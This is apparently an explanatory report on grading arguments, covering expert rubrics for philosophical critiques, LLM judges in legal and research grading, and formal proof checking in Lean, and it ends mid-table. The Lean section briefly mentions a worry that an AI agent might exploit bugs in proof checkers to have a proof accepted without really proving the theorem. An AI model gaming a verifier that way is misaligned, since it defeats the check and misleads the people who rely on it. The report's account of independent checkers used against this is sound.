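In the rubric, centrality and strength are proportions, and their product is the share of the position that the critique refutes. Suppose a position is that Z is 75% likely, because X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true and either is enough for Z. Refuting X would lower the chance of Z from 75% to 50%, a fall of one third, so a critique of X alone has a centrality of about 0.33. If the critique only halves the probability of X, its strength is 0.5, and it refutes about 17% of the position.

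The rubric separates factual correctness from inferential support. A critique whose points are true but irrelevant can score 1 for correctness without weakening the position it criticizes. If a critique adds a false example to a sound objection, it loses points for correctness but usually remains as strong.

Raters also need to know what a position's author would already have considered. If a position recommends a policy because of one advantage, a critique saying only that the policy "could have other downsides" should score 0 for strength, because every supporter already knows that. Cooper and colleagues call such a point "priced in". A rater who doesn't know the debate can't tell which points are priced in.

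### The Aunt Dahlia example

One position in the dataset offers this argument:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

Many philosophers hold that no claim about what ought to be follows from claims about what is, a view known as the is/ought gap. The position is meant to be a counterexample, a valid argument from two descriptive premises to a moral conclusion. According to one critique, the argument doesn't bridge the gap, because premise 1 already contains an "ought".

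That critique fails because premise 1 reports what Aunt Dahlia believes, including the "ought", and makes no moral claim itself. Someone who thinks that nobody has any moral obligations can still accept premise 1, just as an atheist can accept that the Pope believes in God. The critique relies on an unstated warrant, roughly that any premise containing the word "ought" makes a moral claim. That rule also fails for "Many Romans believed that slaves ought to obey their masters", which is a statement about history.

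A better critique in the dataset attacks premise 2. The argument works only if that premise covers Aunt Dahlia's moral beliefs. It then implies that whenever she believes people ought to do something, they ought to do it, which is a moral claim. The person who accepts premise 1 but denies all moral obligations would therefore have to reject premise 2.

Three experts gave the failed critique 0, 0 and 0.05 overall, and the better one 0.95, 1 and 1. Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, gave the failed critique 0.9. Opus 4 wrote that premise 1 is "grammatically descriptive" but "smuggles in normative content" through the belief. It had therefore stated the distinction it needed but failed to apply it. This makes the example stronger evidence of experts' greater care in judging than of their greater knowledge.

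Cooper and colleagues describe the mistake as one of Opus 4's largest on the dataset but of a typical kind, in which the model reached a wrong conclusion with little reasoning. Techniques such as putting worked examples in the prompt made models reason more thoroughly and prevented some of these failures.

To compare two sets of ratings, the researchers calculate a loss, where a lower number means closer agreement. It is a weighted average of the gaps between the two raters' scores:

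loss = 0.5 × gap in overall score + 0.2 × gap in (strength × centrality) + 0.1 × gap in correctness + 0.1 × gap in clarity + 0.05 × gap in dead weight + 0.05 × gap in single issue.

If the human rater gives a critique less than 0.5 for clarity, only the gaps in overall score and clarity count, with equal weight. On the failed critique, Emery Cooper, who rated nearly the whole dataset, gave 0 for strength, correctness and overall quality. Opus 4 gave 0.9 for strength, 1 for correctness and 0.9 overall, and matched Cooper's scores on everything else. Its loss was

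0.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.73.

Caspar Oesterheld's ratings differed from Cooper's only in giving 0.2 for correctness, for a loss of 0.02.

### How closely the experts agreed

Three other experts each rated more than 100 of the critiques that Cooper had rated. This table compares their average losses with those of GPT-5 (August 2025), the best model by this measure, on the same critiques. Cooper's first ratings are the standard for both.

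| Expert | Shared critiques | Expert's loss | GPT-5's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Alexander Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |
| Chi Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |

Oesterheld's scores were therefore about 14 points away from Cooper's on a 100-point scale, and GPT-5's about 21. The other two experts were also closer to Cooper than GPT-5 was, although Kastner's margin of error overlaps with GPT-5's. Even with a loss of 0.139, Oesterheld and Cooper could still disagree considerably about individual critiques.

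The researchers then tested whether discussion would bring the experts closer together. Four of them independently rated the same 52 critiques, and two more rated some of them. They discussed their differences for seven to eight hours over two meetings, and further in writing. They were instructed to change a rating only because of an argument, never just because others disagreed. The experts' ratings differed from the group's final average by 0.081 to 0.127 before the discussions and by 0.058 to 0.069 afterwards. GPT-5's ratings differed from that average by 0.169.

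The comparison somewhat favors the experts, because the average includes their own final ratings but not GPT-5's. Cooper's scores also show how rough a first reading can be. Her initial ratings differed from the final average by 0.123. After she checked her work, but before any discussion, the difference was 0.077. She could see the best LLM judges' ratings while checking, but felt they added little to the benefit of looking again.

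By the end, the experts had narrowed most of their large disagreements to 0.3 or less. In one case, they largely agreed on how strong a critique was, although they held opposite views on whether its conclusion was true. This directly supports the idea that experts can grade an argument without settling the question it addresses, though it is only one case.

Most of the large disagreements arose because raters read the texts differently. They disagreed about a position's intended conclusion, or about how much detail a critique needed to refute the position. Critiques by language models were particularly hard to grade, because some made a correct point, then added text suggesting that the model had not understood it. Raters had to decide how much credit the correct point deserved.

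Raters also disagreed about a critique of the view that being poor doesn't make people less free, since only active interference by others can restrict freedom. The critique compares someone born without legs to someone whose government removed their legs at birth, and argues that it is odd to call only the second person unfree to walk. Cooper gave the critique 0.35 overall, while three others gave it between 0.70 and 0.78. The scores depend on how compelling each rater finds the comparison, and more knowledge of the subject would not necessarily change that.

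Another position is that the state should make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, by relocating people if necessary. One critique of it is that people have a right to choose where they live. Four experts gave this critique scores of 0.13, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.70. They disagreed about whether someone making such a proposal would already have taken that objection into account.

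The main weakness of this evidence is that Cooper and colleagues supplied about 95% of the ratings themselves. Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques. The researchers work on similar problems, wrote the rubric and discussed cases together, so their agreement may partly reflect shared habits of thought. Specialists from other backgrounds might agree less, as experts in many fields do, and the researchers acknowledge that other raters could have produced different results. They also wrote some of the critiques, and their long ones almost always received high ratings. The rating form hid each critique's author, but raters could often recognise a language model's work.

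The shared habits matter because every loss in the study measures distance from these raters' scores. If GPT-5 was right about a critique and Cooper was wrong, GPT-5 still lost points. The same standard applies when outside researchers use the dataset. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), for example, tests models on 747 human-written critiques from the dataset, using one reference rating for each. The paper uses its own prompt because the original seven-dimension prompt was not public, so its losses can't be compared with the published ones.

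### How far automated graders still fall short

The researchers' selection of critiques also affects the gap between GPT-5 and the experts. They had language models write many critiques, then favoured those on which their best LLM judges disagreed, along with some that those judges had rated highly, rightly or wrongly. This made the dataset harder for LLM judges than a random selection would have been. But it was also easier in one respect, because most model-written critiques are weak and most of the researchers' own long critiques are strong, so a judge could do fairly well just by recognising the style. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

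Extra reasoning did not reliably help the models of 2025. The researchers tested this with a second measure, based on pairs of critiques of the same position. When a model ranks a pair in the opposite order to Cooper, its penalty is the difference between her two scores, so reversing a good critique and a bad one adds a larger penalty than reversing two similar ones. Random ratings had an average penalty of 0.173, and GPT-5's was 0.080. The researchers then compared ten pairs of models, in which one model used the "thinking" that companies train models to do before answering and the other did not. Thinking reduced the penalty in six pairs, increased it in three and made no difference in one. No change was larger than 0.015, which is within the margins of error.

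Cooper and colleagues suspect that companies train this kind of thinking mainly on mathematics and code, where answers are easy to check, and that the skill doesn't carry over to philosophy. Their prompt may also explain part of the result, because they told every model to think step by step, so even the models without special thinking wrote out some reasoning first.

In a small test, a 2026 model did benefit from written reasoning. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, a follow-up that uses the same kind of penalty, found that Claude Opus 4.8's penalty was 0.065 when it gave only a rating and 0.050 when it reasoned first. Both are lower than GPT-5's 0.080, although the test may not have used the same critiques.

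By August 2026, the dataset had been renamed Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA) and had grown to 1,461 critiques with 2,140 ratings. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best models were still well below the level the researchers estimate for a near-perfect judge. However, scores had risen steadily since late 2024, and the researchers loosely estimated that models would begin to reach that level in about a year. Claude Opus 5 scored highest on their overall index, with 73.6 out of an estimated achievable 91, but LMCA makes up only 60% of that index.

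The later scores can't be compared with the 2025 losses. As the research organisation Epoch AI explains, the LMCA score is now the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Because the experts disagree with each other, the estimated ceiling is about 85. A correlation also ignores leniency. A judge that added 0.3 to every expert rating would have a perfect correlation, but like GPT-4o in the Polish exam, it could pass work that the experts would fail.

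Automated graders are not always lenient. In *The Counterexample Game* (2026), language models proposed definitions of concepts, looked for counterexamples and then repaired the definitions. Both the five expert annotators and Claude Opus 4.5 rejected many of the counterexamples as invalid. This is encouraging for automated grading of philosophical arguments, but a model can reject many counterexamples without rejecting the same ones as the experts.

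Expert ratings can also improve an automated grader. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports an experiment with Qwen 3.6-27B, an open model that badly overrated weak critiques. On 58 model-written critiques that an expert had rated 0.1 or lower, Qwen's average rating was 0.72, and it rated 29% of them at least 0.9. After training on a few hundred expert-rated critiques, it rated none of the 58 that high. Across five ways of dividing the data into training and test sets, training closed about half the gap between Qwen and Opus 4.8 on the test critiques.

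If such training keeps working, experts may not need to read every analysis. Their ratings would still be needed to train the judge and to check that it had learned the right thing, and a judge trained on one rater could learn that rater's mistakes as well as their skill. For judges of this kind, the strongest case for experts is therefore that they set and check the standard.

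## The case for language models as graders

Supporters of LLM judges can accept that experts set the standard. They argue that experts disagree with one another and have little time, so an LLM judge can stand in for an additional expert even if it makes mistakes. Studies from 2025 and 2026 support this for some kinds of text, but the evidence is more mixed for AI-written text.

### How an LLM judge works

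Any capable language model can act as a judge once someone has decided what it should read and write. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, includes the full prompt for its judge, which grades written solutions to exam cases. The main judge model was GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model.

The prompt begins with general instructions for the judge to be strict but fair and to use no outside sources. A defensible solution should earn comparable points even if it differs from the reference solution. If an early mistake affects later steps, the judge should grade those steps as though the early result were correct, so that the solution doesn't lose points twice for one mistake. This rule resembles the distinction in logic between validity and soundness, because a step can earn credit for following from a false premise.

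The rubric divides 100 points among ten criteria. Reaching the right result is worth up to 20 points, applying the law to the facts up to 15, and language and citation style together only 5. For most criteria, the rubric describes strong, middling and weak answers. For example, a solution earns 13 to 15 points for applying the law if it refers to the facts throughout and gives reasons a reader can follow, and 7 or fewer if it mostly recites definitions.

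The judge then receives the case, a reference solution by a legal expert, and the solution to grade, with no information about who or what wrote it. It returns a score and three to seven sentences of reasons for each criterion, then a total score and an overall pass or fail. Software parses this output and queries the judge again if the format is wrong.

In the prompt, each score comes before the reasons. A language model writes from beginning to end, so if it follows that order, the reasons can't influence the score unless it also reasoned beforehand. Other designs put the reasoning first, with modest results in 2025. *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) tested models as judges of debate speeches and found that written reasoning slightly helped most of the larger ones but made some small ones worse. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon,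 Reichart and Dror, 2025) found that worked examples in the prompt generally helped, while written reasoning and combining several judgments brought no similar gains. Newer models may benefit more from written reasoning, as Claude Opus 4.8 did when it graded philosophical critiques.

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model can give the same text different scores. Many researchers therefore run it several times and take the average, though this doesn't correct an error the model makes every time. Nagl and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini grade AI-written solutions three times each. The scores for a solution had a standard deviation of about 3.5 points, which for three scores means a gap of roughly 6 to 8 points between the highest and lowest. When three human reviewers graded the same solution, the gap was 23.9 points on average. This comparison favors the model because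 it sets one grader's repeated scores against the scores of three different people.

When a judge compares two texts, its choice can depend on which one it reads first. In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) therefore showed their judge each pair of research reports twice, once in each order. If the judge prefers whichever report comes first, each report wins once and the preference cancels out.

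A panel combines the verdicts of several models. Suppose three judges each classify 80% of analyses correctly. The majority will be right about 90% of the time if their errors are independent, but only 80% of the time if all three fail on the same analyses. A panel therefore improves on a single judge only to the extent that its members make different mistakes.

### The standard of a typical expert

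Before rejecting a language model as a grader because it sometimes disagrees with experts, evaluators should consider how often experts disagree with each other. Calderon and colleagues argue that the relevant choice is between using the model and recruiting another person. Using the model is justified if its scores match those of the other graders as well as a new recruit's would. Because the model costs less, using it can be justified even if its scores match slightly less well.

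A raw agreement figure is hard to interpret for the same reason. Suppose experts compare pairs of reports, one of which is better, and each expert picks the better report 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, two experts are both right on 49% of pairs and both wrong on 9%, so they agree on 58%. Even a perfect judge would agree with each of them only 70% of the time. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *AltRA-Test* that this ceiling depends on the task, and that nobody can tell whether a judge's score is good without knowing it.

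Supporters also value consistency. When people divide a large grading job, a text's score depends partly on who graded it, whereas a language model can apply one rubric to every text. A model can also grade the whole set. Nagl and colleagues used GPT-5.4-mini to grade more than 13,000 AI-written answers but could arrange only 180 human reviews, and three per answer would have required about 40,000.

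However, a judge that is as accurate as a typical expert on each text can still do more damage across many, because its consistency keeps its mistakes from averaging out. If fifty engineers each graded one memo like the incident memo, some would probably notice that the new system handled most of the requests. A judge that overlooks this kind of figure could pass all fifty. Matching a typical expert is also a fairly low standard when the alternative is a group of experts who discuss their disagreements, as Cooper and colleagues' raters did.

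### Agreement on AI-written research reports

Artiles and colleagues study ways to generate research ideas that existing researchers are unlikely to think of. Their evaluation needed thousands of comparisons, which they considered too many for expert raters, so they used GPT-5.5 as the judge and checked its judgments against people's on a small sample.

The sample was ten pairs of research reports by an automated system, which had run experiments on AI-generated ideas and written up the results. The researchers recruited 50 people online who had a graduate degree and a background in computer science or AI. Each pair went to five people, who each chose the better report using the same criteria as the judge, without knowing which method had produced either idea.

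GPT-5.5 agreed with individual experts on 68% of their judgments, while two experts who saw the same pair agreed 58% of the time. It also matched the majority of the five experts on 8 of the 10 pairs, which coin flips would do about 5% of the time.

The 58% is the same as in the example above, so a simple model of these results is that each expert is right 70% of the time. If the judge is right a fraction q of the time, and its errors are independent of theirs, it should agree with an expert on

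0.7q + 0.3(1 − q)

of the comparisons. Setting this equal to 0.68 gives q = 0.95, which would make the judge far better than a typical expert. But with only ten pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the 68% runs from 54% to 80%. At 54%, q would be 0.6, which is worse than a typical expert. Any figure above 70% is impossible in this model, unless the judge and the experts share mistakes, for instance because they both favour polished writing.

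The experts and the judge were also comparing whole reports. Artiles and colleagues adapted their criteria from a survey about the coherence, feasibility, novelty and promise of research ideas. A report with a faulty inference could rightly win such a comparison.

*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested a method closer to checking an argument point by point. People wrote 2,593 criteria for 101 research questions, with weights from −5 to 5. A report's score is the sum of the weights of the criteria it meets, divided by the sum of the positive weights. Negative weights deduct points for serious errors. A rubric for the incident memo might give 5 points for comparing incidents per request, 2 for reporting the right number of incidents and 1 for clear writing, and deduct 4 for a conclusion that the figures don't support. The memo is accurate and clear, but it would score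 (2 + 1 − 4) ÷ 8 = −0.125.

Three commercial research systems answered the questions, producing 303 reports. Nine annotators graded the reports, as did GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers measured agreement with macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each possible verdict, which gives rare and common verdicts equal weight. On the 100 memos used earlier to illustrate kappa, the judge's F1 is 0.83 for "valid" and 0.69 for "not valid", so its macro F1 is 0.76.

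With yes-or-no verdicts on every criterion, the judges' macro F1 was between 0.72 and 0.76, depending on the judge and on which system had written the reports. That is at least 12 to 17 percentage points below the best agreement between people. When graders could also choose "partially satisfied", macro F1 fell to between 0.53 and 0.57. Some of this drop is automatic, because random guessing among evenly used verdicts scores 0.50 with two options and 0.33 with three. Allowing for that, the judges still did worse with partial credit.

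The wording of the rubric had a large effect. Adding short examples to each criterion raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's macro F1 on yes-or-no verdicts by 1 to 3 points. When a language model expanded and rephrased the criteria, macro F1 fell from 0.72–0.76 to 0.51–0.56, which is not much better than guessing if the two verdicts were equally common. Sharma and colleagues think the longer versions changed what the criteria meant or emphasised. But in Zhao and colleagues' study, people agreed more when they used criteria that a language model, Claude, had written for each pair of reports.

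These results support using judges for narrow questions that people have written carefully. They are weaker evidence about judging validity, because the criteria also covered things such as tone, format and citations. The experts who wrote the rubrics had strong technical backgrounds and chose familiar subjects, but they weren't specialists in each question.

### Can a judge replace a reviewer?

Calderon and colleagues devised a statistical test, called the alternative annotator test, of whether a language model can replace a human grader. The model and at least three people grade the same sample of texts.

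1. Leave out one of the people. For each text, check whose score is closer to the scores of the remaining people, the judge's or the left-out person's. A tie counts for both.
2. Calculate the share of texts on which the judge was at least as close, and the same share for the person.
3. Test whether the judge's share is significantly higher than the person's share minus an allowance, which reflects the extra cost of human work. If it is, the judge wins against that person.
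4. Repeat this for every person. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose three experts give an essay 55, 60 and 80 points, and a language model judge gives it 65. The judge's score is closer to the average of any two experts' scores than the remaining expert's score is. By this measure, the judge does better than all three experts because its score is near the middle. It would do so even if the essay contained a fatal error that only the first expert had noticed.

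With an allowance of 0.15, a judge that is closer on 45% of texts can win against a person who is closer on 55%, if the sample is large enough.

Nagl and colleagues applied the test to German legal reasoning, which suits rubrics unusually well because a solution must state the legal rule, define its terms, apply them to the facts and draw a conclusion. In Toulmin's terms, the writer must state the warrant, so the judge doesn't have to guess it. The researchers chose 45 solutions to 15 cases: 15 written by people without AI help, 15 by people with it, and 15 by language models. Five reviewers shared the grading, and each solution received three reviews from people who didn't know its origin. Each case's creator also graded its solutions, but without the same blinding.

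The first two columns of figures below show the share of reviewers each judge beat, with an allowance of 0.15. A judge needs 0.50 to pass. The last two columns show how many points above or below the reviewers' average each judge scored.

| Judge | Win rate, human-written | Win rate, AI-written | Gap, human-written | Gap, AI-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.0 | −0.5 |
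| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −2.1 | +1.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.40 | 0.00 | +0.6 | +6.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.40 | 0.00 | +6.8 | +18.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.20 | 0.00 | +2.1 | +5.8 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.00 | 0.00 | +8.7 | +16.7 |

Two of the six judges passed the test on human-written solutions, and all six failed it on AI-written ones. In another version of the test, the researchers used the case creator's grade as the only reference and checked whether the judge came as close to it as each reviewer did. GPT-5.4-mini again scored 0.60 on human-written solutions and 0.00 on AI-written ones.

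Small samples partly explain the failure. Each reviewer graded only 7 to 11 of the AI-written solutions, whereas Calderon and colleagues recommend 50 to 100. GPT-5.4-mini came closer than one reviewer on six of nine AI-written solutions, but this didn't count as a win because nine solutions were too few for statistical significance. Small samples also make the passes uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.4-mini's win rate on human-written solutions runs from 0.15 to 0.95.

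But other measures also got worse on AI-written solutions, which makes chance a less convincing explanation. Averaged over the reviewers, GPT-5.4-mini was at least as close as the person on 62% of the human-written solutions but only 41% of the AI-written ones. The correlation between its scores and the reviewers' average fell from 0.76 to 0.64, and kappa for the pass-or-fail decision fell from 0.60 to 0.40. The researchers note that the judge tended to disagree with people when a solution reached its result by a different route from the reference. A reference solution helps less in such cases because the judge has to work out whether the other route is defensible.

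The judges agreed more on how to rank AI systems than on how many solutions should pass. When each of the other five judges rescored the same solutions by 12 AI systems, its ranking of the systems had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.97 with GPT-5.4-mini's. But the share of solutions that passed ranged from 58% under Claude Opus 4.7 to 88% under Qwen3.5-397B. Almost any of these judges could therefore help someone choose between AI systems, but whether a particular legal opinion is judged reliable could depend on which judge scores it.

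Omar and colleagues, who include all three inventors of the original test, have since tried a new version on a much wider range of tasks. This version lets different people grade different texts, as is common in large projects. It repeatedly draws a panel of human scores for each text, replaces one with the judge's, and measures how much the panel's agreement changes. By default, disagreement may grow by at most 10%. If the people's agreement is 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect, their disagreement is 0.40, so agreement may fall no lower than 0.56 when the judge is on the panel.

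Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The judge passed in 71 of 201 pairings of a model with a dataset (35.3%) with a standard prompt, and in 95 (47.3%) with the best of five prompting techniques for each pairing. In many of the passing cases, agreement rose when the judge replaced a person. Success depended mainly on the task, so a judge's record on one kind of text is weak evidence of how it will do on another. They therefore advise researchers to run the test on their own task, which often takes only about 100 items.

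### Judging debate speeches

Debate speeches are long arguments on questions without official answers, so they are closer to policy memos than most of the texts used to test judges. Sternlicht and colleagues used 631 opening speeches of about 600 words each. Expert debaters gave 152 of them, and older automated methods produced the rest, sometimes by stringing together human-written arguments. Fifteen experienced annotators had rated each speech from 1 to 5 on whether it was a good opening speech for its side.

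Researchers calculated weighted kappa for pairs of annotators who had rated at least 50 of the same speeches, then replaced one member of each pair with a model and calculated it again. Some of the 23 models, which date from 2024 and 2025, agreed with people as well as people agreed with each other. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model, agreed with people more closely than that.

Stronger models also ranked the speeches much as people did, but gave lower scores. Qwen2.5-72B gave the human debaters an average of about 4, as the annotators did, but gave speeches by GPT-2, a language model from 2019, about 1.5, almost two points less than the annotators did. In the German study, most judges were instead too generous to AI-written text, so a judge's leniency on one task is a poor predictor of its leniency on another.

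The study can't show whether the people or the models were right about the GPT-2 speeches. Sternlicht and colleagues suggest that these speeches may flow well but contain weak arguments, in which case a low score could be more accurate. Like the experts in the *DEER* study, the annotators rated overall quality, not the reasoning alone.

### Asking people to approve the judge's scores

Checking a judge by having people review its scores and reasons gives much higher figures. *A Tale of Two Graphs* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces a system that writes research reports and uses LLM judges to evaluate it. Five annotators with research experience reviewed ten of these evaluations, covering 254 criteria. They saw the reports together with the judge's scores and reasons, and marked each score and its reasoning as "reasonable" or "unreasonable". They marked 97.5% of the judgments as reasonable,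 and all five did so for 88.6% of the criteria.

This result doesn't show that the judge was more accurate than GPT-5.5, which agreed with experts only 68% of the time, because the experts in that study chose without seeing GPT-5.5's choices. Here the annotators first saw the judge's score and its written argument, and could approve both without working through the reports themselves. An LLM judge's reasons may look right at first glance, as the AI-written judgments in the Polish exam did.

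"Reasonable" is also an easier standard to meet than "correct". If one expert gives a legal solution 55 points and another gives it 65, each might call the other's score reasonable. Experts could therefore call nearly all of a judge's scores reasonable even if those scores were consistently ten points too high.

Shi and colleagues could have measured this effect by altering some of the judge's scores and reasons before showing them to the annotators. If the annotators had endorsed most of the altered judgments too, the 97.5% would be weak evidence of the judge's accuracy. A simpler design is to have annotators score the reports before seeing the judge's scores.

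## The case for translating arguments into formal logic

Human readers and LLM judges can both accept a bad inference because it reads well, so supporters of formal methods want software to make the final decision. A person or a language model restates each premise and the conclusion in a formal language, and a program checks whether the conclusion follows. The program applies fixed rules to symbols, so fluent prose and a believable conclusion don't affect the result. *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?* (2025) suggests that such translation could let people monitor the output and reasoning of language models in real time. In mathematics, the method already confirms arguments too long for anyone to read. Memos and legal opinions are harder because they omit premises and use words with several possible translations.

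### How a solver checks an argument

The usual formal language is first-order logic, which has symbols for things, their properties and relations, and the words "all" and "some". "All toasters are made of gold" becomes

∀x (Toaster(x) → Gold(x)),

which means "for every x, if x is a toaster, then x is made of gold". Once the other premise and the conclusion are in the same form, a solver looks for a counterexample, a situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. It does this by adding the negation of the conclusion to the premises and testing whether all these statements could be true together. If they can't, the argument is valid. Here, a counterexample would need a toaster that isn't a time-travel device. But the premises make every toaster gold and everything gold a time-travel device, so there is no counterexample.

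An argument with contradictory premises counts as valid whatever its conclusion, because the premises can never all be true and so no counterexample exists. Akinfaderin and Diallo (2026), whose system *FregeLogic* pairs language models with a solver, therefore test the premises for consistency first. Without that test, a report that contradicted itself could pass as valid.

A solver may also run out of time, since no program can determine the validity of every argument in first-order logic. For long arguments, a person or an AI usually writes out a proof, and a proof checker tests each step. If the checker rejects the proof, a different proof might still show that the conclusion follows.

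When the software accepts an argument, the formal conclusion follows from the formal premises, but the premises may still be false and the formulas may not mean what the text means. As Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) point out in *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization*, a survey of the field, nothing in the formula Cube(x) makes it mean "x is a cube" rather than "x is a room". The software would give the same verdict either way, so someone has to record what each symbol means and check that the formulas use it correctly.

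### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics is the strongest case for formal checking, because mathematicians aim at strict validity and can state all their premises. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is a language for writing such proofs, and every Lean proof must pass a check by a small program called the kernel.

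On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude. It was 17 million lines long, so a referee reading one line every second, day and night, would need more than six months to read it. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct, subject to four conditions.

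| What had to be true | How the communities checked it |
|---|---|
| The formal statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis | Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the statement in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics |
| The code compiles | Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same proof file |
| The code proves that exact statement | Two independent tools compared the proved theorem with Mathlib's statement |
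| The proof is valid | Lean's kernel and several independently written checkers accepted it |

Sutherland (2026) recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 modules of the code compiled and that the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. The axiom check matters because Lean accepts axioms without proof, so an author could add one that makes any statement provable, including the hypothesis.

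A checker can also have bugs. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and that people found several within a short time in Lean's kernel and other checkers. Some worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof, though Breitner had not seen an agent do so unasked. Running several checkers guards against this, because they are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner also wrote a checker, con-leche, and formally proved that it cannot accept a false proof if standard set theory is consistent. Con-leche was one of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof.

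Software could carry out most of this work, but deciding whether the formal statement expressed the Riemann hypothesis took people who understood both.

### Does the formal statement say what the author meant?

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a mathematician's blog post on how to interpret such claims, gives an example of a theorem misstated in Lean. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A Lean version that refers to "natural numbers" compiles and looks right, but it is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

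Anyone who tried to prove the statement would discover that mistake. A statement that is true but weaker than intended can go unnoticed. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, some with Lean code. According to the same post, around 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did, but a reader who saw only that Lean had accepted the code could easily assume so. One paper contains a claimed proof of a conjecture open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is one of the paper's corollaries.

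The Riemann hypothesis was relatively safe from this problem. The project described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) added the statement to Mathlib well before Alpöge's proof, so nobody had worded it to suit the proof. Other statements are much harder to check. The classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom formalized in 2026, needs about 5,600 lines of definitions just to state. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the most irregular groups carefully.

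Language models can help to check translations. Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, tested eight models on 460 ordinary-language mathematical statements paired with formal translations, 296 of which contained errors. The models had to match each phrase with its formal counterpart and label the match as faithful or not. Overall verdicts drawn from GPT-6 Astra's labels were right 93.1% of the time, averaged over faithful and unfaithful translations, but the model found every error in only 34.3% of the faulty translations. It found the error in about 71% of translations that had just one, and all the errors in 4.5% of those that had two or more.

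The overall verdict is enough to reject a faulty translation, but someone who fixes only the errors Astra lists would often leave another in place. Human experts miss such errors too. For example, one textbook theorem covers both real and complex numbers, but its formal version covered only complex ones. That version was the official answer in an earlier set of test problems until other experts corrected it.

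The researchers also tested 85 cases in which they had removed the context that settled what a statement meant. Astra recognised only 28.2% of these cases as undecidable and picked a reading for the rest. When the researchers supplied context for either reading, it judged both correctly 96.9% of the time. Defining terms explicitly would therefore make the translation much easier to check.

### Syllogisms with believable and unbelievable conclusions

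SemEval-2026 Task 11, a research competition held in early 2026, tested translation on simple arguments in everyday words. Teams built systems to judge the validity of syllogisms, which draw a conclusion from two premises. The organisers varied believability independently of validity because language models tend to confuse the two. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Shaikh, Naqi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of each combination.

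| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | All cats are animals. Luna is a cat. So Luna is an animal. | All birds can swim. Eagles are birds. So eagles can swim. |
| Invalid | All dogs have fur. Some pets have fur. So some pets are dogs. | All rocks are soft. All clouds are soft. So rocks are clouds. |

The organisers measured a system's content effect from its accuracy on these four groups. They took the average gap between valid and invalid arguments of equal believability, and the average gap between believable and unbelievable arguments of equal validity. The content effect is the mean of the two, in percentage points. The score is

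score = accuracy ÷ (1 + ln(1 + content effect)),

where ln is the natural logarithm. A perfect system scores 100. The English test had 191 syllogisms, or about 48 in each group. A single mistake lowers accuracy to 99.48% and produces a content effect of about 1.04, so the score falls to

99.48 ÷ (1 + ln 2.04) = 58.

Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026) criticise this property in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*. They calculate that a system with 98% accuracy and no real bias would still show a content effect of about 2.3 by chance, and would get less than half the score of a perfect system. Only four submissions to the English validity task had a content effect that chance could not easily explain, so accuracy is the better measure for comparing the systems.

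Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues (2026), in *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, had Gemini 3 Flash rewrite each argument in standard sentences such as "All B are A". A program then identified the argument's form and checked whether it was one of the 24 valid forms out of the 256 possible for a syllogism. Fu, He and colleagues (2026) also combined a language model with a lookup of the 24 forms, and both teams scored 100. Kartáč and colleagues used a much smaller model, Qwen3 4B, to translate the arguments into first-order logic for the solver Prover9.

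Akinfaderin and Diallo had five classifiers, built from Llama 4 and Qwen3-32B models, vote on each argument. They used the Z3 solver's answer only when the vote was 3–2. Their figures come from the 960 training examples, using data held back when the classifiers were chosen, while the other rows come from the 191 test examples.

| System | What decides validity | Accuracy | Content effect | Score |
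|---|---|---|---|---|
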